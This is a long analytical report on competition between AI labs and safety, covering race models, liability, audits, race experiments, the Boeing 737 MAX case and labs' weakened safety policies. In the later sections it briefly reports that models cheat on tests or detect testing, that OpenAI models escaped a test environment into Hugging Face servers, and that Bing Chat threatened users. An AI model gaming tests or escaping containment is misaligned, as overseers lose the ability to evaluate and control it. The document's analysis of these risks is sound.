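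Tan expects the effect of monitoring to depend on the stage of the race. While each side can see that the other is years from success, it can take its time. Near the end, a side that sees it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

Fudenberg and Koh report that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and that Altman, Hassabis and Musk voiced support. Such statements are easy to make, but they could help if they made each lab more confident that the others would hold back.

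### A race of 18 months or 69

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan calculates how much competition might speed up the most dangerous stage of AI development. This "takeoff period" begins when AI can automate the engineering of new AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's model, three competing labs get through it in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint profits.

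Each of the three labs chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. With a one-year lead over two tied rivals, its chance is 55%, compared with one in three when all three are tied. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three hoped to earn.

Delaying by a month reduces the value of a lab's expected income by 0.25% because the income arrives later, and by another 2.5% because the lab becomes less likely to win the prize. If all three labs delayed by a month, each would get the full reduction in risk, but a lab that delays alone gets only a third of it because the other two carry on. A lab will therefore delay alone only if a joint delay would reduce the risk by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

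In general, a lab accepts the delay if the reduction in risk is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly cost of receiving income later, κ the effect of a month's lead on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of everything the labs stand to earn. (Risk here means the hazard added up over the whole takeoff period.) Under a common rule the labs' relative positions do not change, and the hurdle is only r, or 0.25%.

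Labs therefore race faster both because they compete for the prize and because each ignores the hazard that falls on its rivals. Gan separates the two effects by removing one cause at a time.

| | Risk reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both forces | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
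| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Ignored hazard only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule cuts the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%, if it comes first, but only 39% if the labs first start counting all the hazard from their own research. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard responds three times as strongly to the prize as one that counts all of it.

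More labs also make this race faster. Going from two labs to four shortens the takeoff period from almost 28 months to less than 15 and raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 81%.

One lab can do little by itself. If it nearly stops its capability research, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if all three labs obeyed it. Most of the reduction comes from removing one lab's share of the hazard, since the chance would still fall to about 61% if the rivals did not slow down at all.

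Most of the important numbers in Gan's model are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. Gan also assumed that racing labs use half of their computing power for capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The contest was bound to look important, because nothing else in the model could explain such a fast race.

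If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, the contest accounts for 69% of the reduction when it is removed first and 20% when it is removed second. The method fails below about 12%, because the labs would then go faster than Gan assumed even with no prize to win. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, but those are not estimates for a world in which labs are already racing through takeoff at full speed.

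The 69 months are also an extreme case, in which capability research almost stops. If a common rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most a year, the best such rule would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 47%. Gan's comparison includes only the labs' earnings, so it leaves out what the public would lose by waiting for better AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the labs.

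### Where fear of missing a platform shift fits

None of these models includes companies' memory of the shift to smartphones, but that memory could still affect the race by making second place look worse than it is. This corresponds to more enmity in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a smaller share for the follower in Tan's, and either a larger prize or a contest in which a short lead counts for more in Gan's.

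When Gan makes the contest half as decisive, the three labs take 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If this weaker contest is the true one and the labs race for 18 months only because they exaggerate the advantage of being first, correcting their mistake would slow the race by 11 months without any new law. A smaller prize has a similar effect.

Companies may be exaggerating how bad it would be to lose the AI race. Microsoft comfortably survived its defeat in phones, and customers can switch between AI models more easily than between phones. But AI that speeds up its own development could give the leader an advantage that no phone maker had. If so, the comparison with smartphones may make second place look better than it would be.

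Correcting one company's view would also achieve little, for the same reason that one lab's restraint achieves little. All the main competitors would have to change their minds, and each would have to know that the others had.

Some of the gap in payoffs between first and second place is real. A lab that has promised to buy tens of billions of dollars of computing a year may go bankrupt if it comes second, even in a market that would have supported two firms if the lab had not signed those contracts.

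### Liability and sharing the prize

If only the firm that deploys has to pay for a disaster in Tan's race, the cost no longer cancels out when a firm decides whether to deploy. In the example with a 10% risk, a liability of $800 billion would offset the $80 billion advantage of leading. For firms to deploy only when it benefits both of them, whatever the size of the prize, the liability must equal the combined harm to the two firms, which is $4 trillion.

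No AI company could pay that much. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses this problem of "judgment-proof" firms. A company with $50 billion of assets would lose the same amount in a $50 billion accident as in a $4 trillion one, so the threat of a larger bill does not make it more careful.

Tan proposes that firms deposit money before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Because that loss would be certain, a deposit of $80 billion could be enough to make leading no longer worthwhile, rather than the $800 billion the formula suggests. Someone would still have to decide which systems are safe enough to certify.

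Trout would require developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, preferably from a specialised insurer that they own jointly. The insurer would want to prevent accidents and could inspect developers or charge careless ones more. Insurance can also make developers less careful, since the insurer covers their losses, and Trout concludes that it reduces harm only under the right conditions. He works for a company that insures AI, although he states that it did not fund the research.

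Companies could also share the prize through a "windfall clause", a promise made in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. For this to restrain the firms in Tan's model as fully as the $4 trillion liability would, the follower would have to receive about 49% of the prize. Such an even split would make hurrying pointless, but it would also remove much of the reason to invest. The cloud companies Microsoft and Amazon already share the prize to some extent, because each has investments in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the labs themselves have no such protection against coming second.

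### Limits on speed and open research

Of the remedies in Gan's model, only a common limit on research and the immediate publication of all capability findings slow the labs to 69 months. The limit has to be binding on every lab, because each would gain by breaking a voluntary promise, and hidden progress would make cheating easier. Agreements between competitors to slow down may conflict with competition law. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms.

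If publication gives all the labs every discovery at once, none can get ahead, so speed no longer helps a lab win the prize. Each lab's research also advances all of its rivals, so speeding up increases the danger from every lab, including itself. The labs therefore choose the slower pace out of self-interest.

In practice, openness is much less complete. Meta has released finished models for download, but a company can do that and still preserve part of its lead by keeping its latest research private for a time. Published findings would also reach foreign labs that publish nothing in return. Gan's model covers only the danger that humans lose control of AI, so it omits the risk that criminals would use what the labs published.

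### Audits under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check these controls, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results.

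The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. President Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

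Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speed. But audits could make the labs do more safety work. If every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The labs would offset part of the benefit by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, using computing power that now serves customers. The risk would still fall more than it does when one lab almost stops its capability research. The Accord does not set a minimum for safety research.

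The model also leaves out what an auditor might do with a bad result. An auditor who could delay a release would in effect limit speed, but one who could only advise the company would have to persuade managers to wait while competitors went ahead.

Auditors also compete with one another. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a professional auditor, calls for rules so that careless auditors cannot undercut careful ones. He would benefit from such rules, but the concern is reasonable because a lab in a hurry has a reason to choose the auditor who asks for the fewest delays. The Accord also does not require companies to publish audit results. Publishing them would let outsiders compare auditors and might give each lab some evidence of whether its rivals were being careful.

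## Experiments and comparisons from other fields

Models of AI races assume that competitors will take less care when care slows them down. Researchers have tested this by paying people to race each other in experiments and by measuring the work of scientists who compete to publish first. The investigation of two air crashes shows how a rival's product affected safety decisions at a large company. None of this evidence comes from AI companies.

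### A race for a £2 prize

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired online workers and asked each to run a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points. Two Safe players earned 1 each, two Unsafe players earned 2 each, and if the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2.

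The winner of the race could suffer a setback that wiped out everything she had earned in it. If she had always chosen Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on her group, and if she had chosen it half the time, the risk was half that. Players who lost the race faced no setback.

Two players who always chose Safe could each expect about 59 points. Two who always chose Unsafe could each expect about 61 points in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, but only 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. In the two riskier groups, then, a pair that always chose Unsafe lost more than half the points it could have expected from playing safe.

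Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected Unsafe choices to depend on a player's appetite for risk, which they measured with a separate choice between gambles. Both predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and those who had picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose it.

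The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, but their backgrounds also differed from the other participants'. About 69% came from South Africa, compared with 23% of those in the 60% group. Once the analysis adjusted for such differences, the effect of the risk level was no longer statistically significant.

### What the players responded to

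Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. The clearest pattern was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest model, the coefficient was 0.607, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. If there were no real effect, chance would produce one at least this large about 0.2% of the time (p = 0.002).

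The estimate was smaller, at 0.282 (p = 0.057), in the preregistered kind of model, which gives each pair its own general tendency to play Unsafe. But the pairing was random, so that tendency may have come from players copying each other.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. In the fullest model, each step of lead lowered the log odds of an Unsafe choice by 0.296, which was barely significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.048). Leaving out players' first-round choices shrank the reduction to 0.238, which was not significant (p = 0.113). In a simpler model, players who were ahead seemed slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

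The −0.296 figure also applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. Adding the model's other coefficients gives the effect of a lead in other cases.

| Choices in the previous round | Effect of a one-step lead on the log odds of Unsafe | A 50% chance of Unsafe becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | 54% |
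| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

If anything, players who had just chosen Unsafe were more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. Several of these effects are small and may be due to chance, but the results do not support a general rule that falling behind makes people careless.

Where trailing players did choose Unsafe more often, they may simply have been trying to earn more points. A player too far behind to catch up no longer risked a setback and earned 1.4 points more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival did. An AI lab in second place still risks a setback, because its model could cause an accident whether or not a competitor is ahead.

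Fernández Domingos and Han describe the findings about rivals and race position as exploratory. Someone who checks ten unrelated patterns has about a 40% chance of finding at least one with a p-value below 0.05 by luck. Luck would be less likely to produce the copying result than the race-position result, but both need to be tested again with new participants and predictions fixed in advance. Everyone in this experiment had a rival, so it cannot show that competition made anyone less safe. A repeat should also include people who develop the technology without a rival.

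### Contestants who are behind

According to Fernández Domingos and Han, earlier tournament experiments generally found that contestants took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize. A contestant who will finish second by playing safe loses little if a gamble fails.

A leader's best choice depends on whether its gamble and its rival's tend to succeed or fail together. If they do, the leader can protect its lead by copying the rival. In *Risk-Taking Tournaments*, Petra Nieken and Dirk Sliwka (2010) studied pairs in which one player could start with a lead and each chose a safe or a risky strategy. Participants mostly behaved as the theory predicted. AI labs use similar methods and chips, so a shortcut that works for one will often work for another. A leading lab might therefore take the same shortcut as a rival just to stay ahead.

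Being far behind can have a different effect on risk-taking from being slightly behind. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero (2012) examined weightlifting competitions. Weightlifters announce the weight they will attempt, so the researchers could measure intended risk separately from the result. Competitors just behind the leaders took the most risk, while the leaders and those near the bottom took less. Similarly, König and his colleagues found that managers committed money to counter a feared loss only when they felt they had some control over it.

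Evidence from finance is mixed. Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks (1996) reported that managers of American investment funds who were behind at mid-year increased their funds' risk more than managers who were ahead. Jeffrey Busse (2001) repeated the analysis with daily instead of monthly returns and did not find the effect.

*Competition for Novelty Reduces Information Sampling in a Research Game* (Leo Tiokhin and Maxime Derex, 2019) compared people with and without competitors, which the AI race experiment did not do. Participants gathered information before guessing the answer to a puzzle. Some were paid for every correct guess, while others could lose the reward to a faster competitor. Those with a competitor gathered less information and made more mistakes, as the researchers had predicted. This is better evidence that competition itself leads people to cut corners, although a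 wrong guess in a game harms nobody else.

### Scientists who race to publish

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) tested whether competition makes scientists rush, using about 20,000 protein structures from the Protein Data Bank. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in this public archive. It records how well each proposed shape fits the experimental data, which gives an objective measure of quality.

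To estimate how promising each protein had looked before anyone solved its structure, the researchers predicted how often other scientists would cite the work, using facts such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of promise were about 60% more likely than those at the 10th to have two teams working on them at once. Scientists also finished their structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

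Promising proteins might be harder to solve, but that seems to explain little of the drop in quality. When Hill and Stein accounted for the proteins' size, a good guide to difficulty, the estimated drop shrank by only about a tenth. The drop also appeared when they compared different projects by the same lead scientist, so careless scientists choosing the most promising proteins cannot explain it.

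Hill and Stein's best comparison uses structural genomics groups, which receive public money to map many kinds of protein and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. These groups have less reason to fear that a rival will publish first. If promising proteins are harder to map well, that difficulty should lower the quality of these groups' work too. Their quality was lower for more promising proteins, but the drop was much smaller than elsewhere. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, which by this estimate made scientists finish the promising proteins more than four months sooner and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

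However, structures that two teams had raced to solve were not significantly worse than other structures of similar size. Hill and Stein explain that the archive shows only the races that took place, while a team may also rush because it fears a rival that does not exist. They therefore compared human proteins, which attract more competition, with those of other species, and found that the human structures were finished sooner and with lower quality. This method works only if human proteins differ in no other way that affects quality. For example, a scientist with no competitor might still hurry to solve a human protein because patients need a drug.

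A survey experiment avoids some of these difficulties. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told a randomly chosen group that another team was almost certainly doing the same work, and told the rest that this was unlikely. Those with a likely rival planned to finish the project in 11 months instead of 17, about a third less time, but their score for planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower, with somewhat larger cuts in repeat and additional experiments. When Hill and Stein extended the survey to more than 8,000 researchers, competition also reduced planned checks in most other fields. However, fewer than one in ten of the scientists they contacted replied, and those who did may have understated how much they would cut corners.

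Scientists also seem to fear coming second more than they should. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations. The structural biologists they surveyed expected coming second to be worse than it was. Executives who compare AI with smartphones could also be overestimating how much they would lose by coming second.

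Later teams repaired most of the poor structures, usually by doing an entirely new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971, which is more than it would have cost for the first teams to work more slowly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how competition with Airbus influenced the plane's design. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after investigating for 18 months and obtaining about 600,000 pages of records.

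In December 2010, Airbus offered a version of its A320 with engines that promised to cut fuel use by up to 15%. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that Boeing would probably design a new plane rather than put new engines on the 737. That spring, American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for more than a decade, warned Boeing's chief executive that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By August, Boeing had decided to put new engines on the 737 after all. One analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new plane.

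Because the 737 sits low to the ground, that decision meant mounting the larger engines further forward and higher on the wings, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. It relied on one sensor, although the plane had two. In both crashes, false readings from that sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover.

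Boeing also wanted airlines to move their pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training, because the training would have made the plane more expensive to adopt. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the regulator required it. Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

In 2015, a Boeing engineer questioned the reliance on a single sensor, and in 2016 others raised concerns about faulty readings and repeated activation. A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". The House committee concluded that Boeing had dismissed the engineers' concerns or done too little about them. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, managers had put countdown clocks in conference rooms, and Congressman Rick Larsen told reporters that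 the clocks made clear to employees that meeting deadlines came before safety.

The sequence of events in 2011 is good evidence that a rival's product changed Boeing's plans, but it is harder to blame Airbus for everything that followed. Current and former employees told the committee that financial goals had been displacing engineering ones since Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Boeing also spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, so it could have afforded more testing. Boeing had designed its previous new airliner, the 787, before the new A320 existed, and that plane had battery fires that investigators linked to flawed safety assumptions and weak oversight. Like Nokia's fall, the case drew attention only because it ended badly.

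Some of the people who checked the MAX on the regulator's behalf were Boeing employees. One of them raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not pass them to the regulator. The internal teams that AI companies promised to set up under the White House Accord could face the same conflict of loyalty.

By January 2020, Boeing estimated the cost of the crashes at almost $19 billion, far more than it had hoped to save by not designing a new plane. The prospect of such losses gives a company a strong reason to be careful, but it did not stop Boeing from taking shortcuts.

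### What carries over to AI companies

Participants in the AI race experiment earned £2 for taking part and up to £5 more. People may be careless with such small sums, or treat the race as a game they are meant to win. But the scientists and the Boeing managers also cut corners, with their careers and large sums at stake, so small stakes alone cannot explain the behaviour. Large stakes do change how decisions are made. An AI company has lawyers, safety staff and a board, any of whom may object to a hasty release. As threat-rigidity theory predicts, a threatened organisation may also fall back on familiar routines, which could protect safety in a lab that routinely tests its models thoroughly.

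These cases also differ in who bears the harm. In the race experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. An AI company would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, as in the race models. This should make corner-cutting more tempting than it was in the experiment, unless people are more careful when they can hurt others. In structural biology, the burden of correcting poor work fell on other scientists, who could do it because a bad structure can be replaced. Some AI accidents might be impossible to correct.

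People respond to what they believe about their rivals, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI companies. Scientists shortened their plans after reading one sentence about a competing team. AI companies also know little about how close their rivals are to a release, so rumours could have a similar effect on them. Only the labs' own records, though, can show whether competition has shortened their testing.

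None of these studies tested whether an earlier defeat makes people less careful. Players in the race experiment started even and had no history with each other. Hill and Stein measured how losing a race affected scientists' publications and careers, but not whether it made them rush later work. Boeing's executives were responding to an order they were about to lose, not one they had lost years before.

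### An experiment on memory

An experiment could test the effect of memory by deciding at random who has something to regret. In the first stage, each participant would run a company and choose when to adopt a new technology, under rules that made waiting attractive enough that most people waited. A random draw would then decide which of those who waited lost their market to a faster rival, so only luck would separate the two groups. The researchers would then pay both groups the same amount, so that the losers would not take risks in the second stage just to recover their money.

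A week later, everyone who had waited would enter a race like the one Fernández Domingos and Han designed, with a new opponent and an equal start. An accident would wipe out both players' earnings, so the harm would be shared. The main measure would be each player's choice in the first round, before they had seen any move by the opponent that they could copy. If those who had lost by waiting chose Unsafe more often than those who had waited without losing, the memory of the loss would be the likely cause.

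Half the participants would be in a race where second place was worth almost nothing, as in smartphones, and half in one where it was worth nearly as much as first, as in cloud computing. Before playing, everyone would read the exact prizes and estimate how much they would lose by coming second. If a past loss made people exaggerate the danger, those who had suffered one should overestimate this amount and play Unsafe more often, even when second place paid well.

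The experiment would need to be fairly large. If half the players normally chose Unsafe and a remembered loss raised this to 60%, researchers would need almost 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The groups in the AI race experiment had between 97 and 136 people.

Losing a game is still very different from losing the phone market. The Protein Data Bank offers a more realistic test because it records which teams narrowly won and lost earlier races. Researchers could check whether the losing teams finished their next promising structure faster and with lower quality than the winning teams. They would have to account for how losing affected a team's funding, since a team short of money may hurry for that reason alone.

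## Safety practice at the frontier labs under competition

AI companies publish little about how long they test a model or who can delay its release, so outsiders have to rely on leaked documents, staff who talk to reporters, and the companies' own writing. These sources describe several cases of labs giving up some caution while a competitor was close, and a run of cases from 2026 in which labs slowed down.

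### Bard and Bing Chat

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At a Google staff meeting in December, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity by not yet releasing its own chatbot, LaMDA, to the general public. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, replied that Google had to be more conservative than a small start-up because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation, CNBC reported.

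Google's managers soon declared a "code red", according to the New York Times. In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted when releasing AI. The company also planned a "green lane" to speed up its fairness and ethics reviews of products. The main change in those few weeks was ChatGPT's success, not any improvement in LaMDA's safety, so this is about the most direct evidence outsiders can get that a competitor caused a company to lower its standards.

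Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a new version of Bing. Google's advertisement included a false answer from Bard, that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had done so in 2004. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on the day Reuters reported the mistake. Some of that fall probably reflected investors' worry that Microsoft was ahead, which would have given Google a reason to hurry more.

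Bard opened to users in the United States and Britain in March. Bloomberg reported the following month that some employees who tested it had begged the company not to launch, and one had called it a pathological liar. Jen Gennai, who ran the team that reviewed AI products for ethical problems, had overruled her own reviewers' finding that Bard was not ready. She said that a group of senior managers had made the decision and had approved only a limited experiment. Google tested Bard, but the testers had less power to stop its release.

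Google was defending its search business, which is enough to explain its behaviour even if past defeats played no part. Past defeat is a more plausible motive for Microsoft, which had long been losing to Google in search. Satya Nadella told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. But Microsoft also had an ordinary commercial motive, since it told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion a year in revenue.

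The new Bing included a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology. Within days, users found that it became hostile or strange in long conversations. It threatened some of them, and it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions, but began relaxing the limit a few days later. The company said it had not fully foreseen people using the chatbot for entertainment. However, a user of a trial version in India had complained the previous November that it was rude. Microsoft admitted in 2024 that some of its early trials had used a forerunner of GPT-4 without first getting approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

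The pressure on Microsoft's staff to release AI models quickly began before any rival had launched a successful chatbot. In October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Microsoft cut a team that advised its product designers on ethics from about 30 people to seven. According to a recording obtained by the newsletter Platformer, a vice-president told the team that Kevin Scott and Nadella were putting heavy pressure on staff to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. Microsoft closed the team in March 2023 but kept a separate office that set its rules for responsible AI.

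The second statement is an email from Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, which the New York Times reported in April 2023. He wrote that it would be a fatal error at that moment to "worry about things that can be fixed later". When the industry moves to a new technology, he argued, the first company with a product "is the long-term winner just because they got started first". No other known document from a large AI company links a belief about platform shifts so directly to taking less care. The belief is doubtful, since Google was not first in search and Android came after the iPhone. Schillace did not mention Microsoft's defeats in the quoted passages, so the email is better evidence of a theory about platform shifts than of a painful memory of one.

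He was roughly right about Bing Chat, whose behavior Microsoft greatly improved with one simple limit. The same attitude is riskier with models that can break into other people's computers.

### Days instead of months

A shorter test is corner-cutting only if competition is the reason for it, and companies rarely say so.

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that staff had compressed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The date suggests that OpenAI wanted to get ahead of Google's announcements, but it does not prove that the tests would otherwise have been longer.

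The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers only days to evaluate o3, compared with about six months for GPT-4, an older and less capable model. One current tester called the change "reckless", a remark repeated in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people familiar with the work said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

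The quality of the tests also drew complaints. OpenAI had promised to train special versions of its models on dangerous material, such as weapons-related biology, to see how much a determined criminal could get out of them. It had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. Staff also tested unfinished versions, which a former employee considered bad practice because the company kept changing the model afterwards.

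Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that it had automated many tests and that the unfinished versions of its models were nearly identical to the final ones. Automation can save time, but it helps least with dangers that nobody has thought of yet. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

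City AM and The Decoder both relied on the Financial Times, so they don't independently confirm its report. The newspaper's sources were mostly anonymous, and safety testers have an interest in asking for more time. Still, the sources named competitors as the reason for cutting corners, which makes their accounts better evidence than the dates alone. All the competitors they named were developing AI at the time, and OpenAI had never owned a platform that it could lose.

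How often a company releases models also limits how long it can test them. A company that releases a model every two months and tests each for six months always has three in testing, and every model is six months old when customers get it. Few companies would accept that delay while competitors release sooner. Testing time can therefore remain under pressure even when nobody decides that safety matters less.

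By July 2026 outside testers had the same complaint. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers said they now had days, rather than the previous weeks, to study a model before release. They did not say which labs had cut their time. Many had to share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limits. Testers who demand more time may not be invited back. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the independent evaluator METR, explained that labs give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

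Testers need more time than they used to because newer models sometimes cheat on tests or recognise that they are being tested. Good tests have also become expensive. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds them, wanted to test whether models could exploit serious unpublished software flaws, but information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Competition between labs explains the short deadlines but not these costs.

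In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and read 956 passwords and other secrets inside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A longer wait before release would not have prevented this accident, the most serious of that summer, because it happened during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, concluded that outsiders should examine models while companies are still training them. The number of days before a public release is therefore a weaker sign of a lab's caution than it was in 2023.

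### Promises that depend on competitors

Most frontier labs have a written policy on what they will do if their models become dangerous. These policies are voluntary, and the companies can change them. Several now make some precautions depend on what competitors do.

Google DeepMind had such a provision by February 2025. It recommended some protections for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them itself might depend on whether others did.

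That April, four days after the Financial Times published its report, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has actually changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These are real restrictions, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, noticed that the new policy also no longer generally required tests of specially trained versions of its models, a change the company had left out of its summary. OpenAI had reportedly been skipping those tests.

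Anthropic's change attracted more attention because the company had presented itself as more careful than its competitors. Its first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME (as quoted by Semafor) that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

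Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

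An appendix sets out what Anthropic still promises for "highly capable" models, which could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, in one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
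| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own precautions match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix does not include a promise to delay when several labs are close together and at least one of them is careless. The race models predict the most danger in that situation, which is probably also the usual one. The first promise also lapses once a competitor catches up.

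The change was smaller than it looked, because the earlier promise already had exceptions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces them through the old versions. In 2023 Anthropic could relax its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could also do so if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic now starts from weaker future precautions and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead, whereas before it started from strong ones that it could weaken if others did not match them.

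Anthropic, for example, changed protection against theft of its models by foreign governments from a commitment to a recommendation for the industry. It kept every existing safeguard but gave up a promise about the future and, with it, some of the policy's authority over managers who wanted to continue.

Competition was one of several reasons for the policy change. Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger level, that government action had been slow, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because doing so could have forced the company to stop.

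They were critical at first but came to see the new policy more favourably. They thought an honest statement of what Anthropic would do was better than a promise it would not keep, and they valued its new public reports on risk. They also thought the company could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. Their main worry about other labs was that those labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

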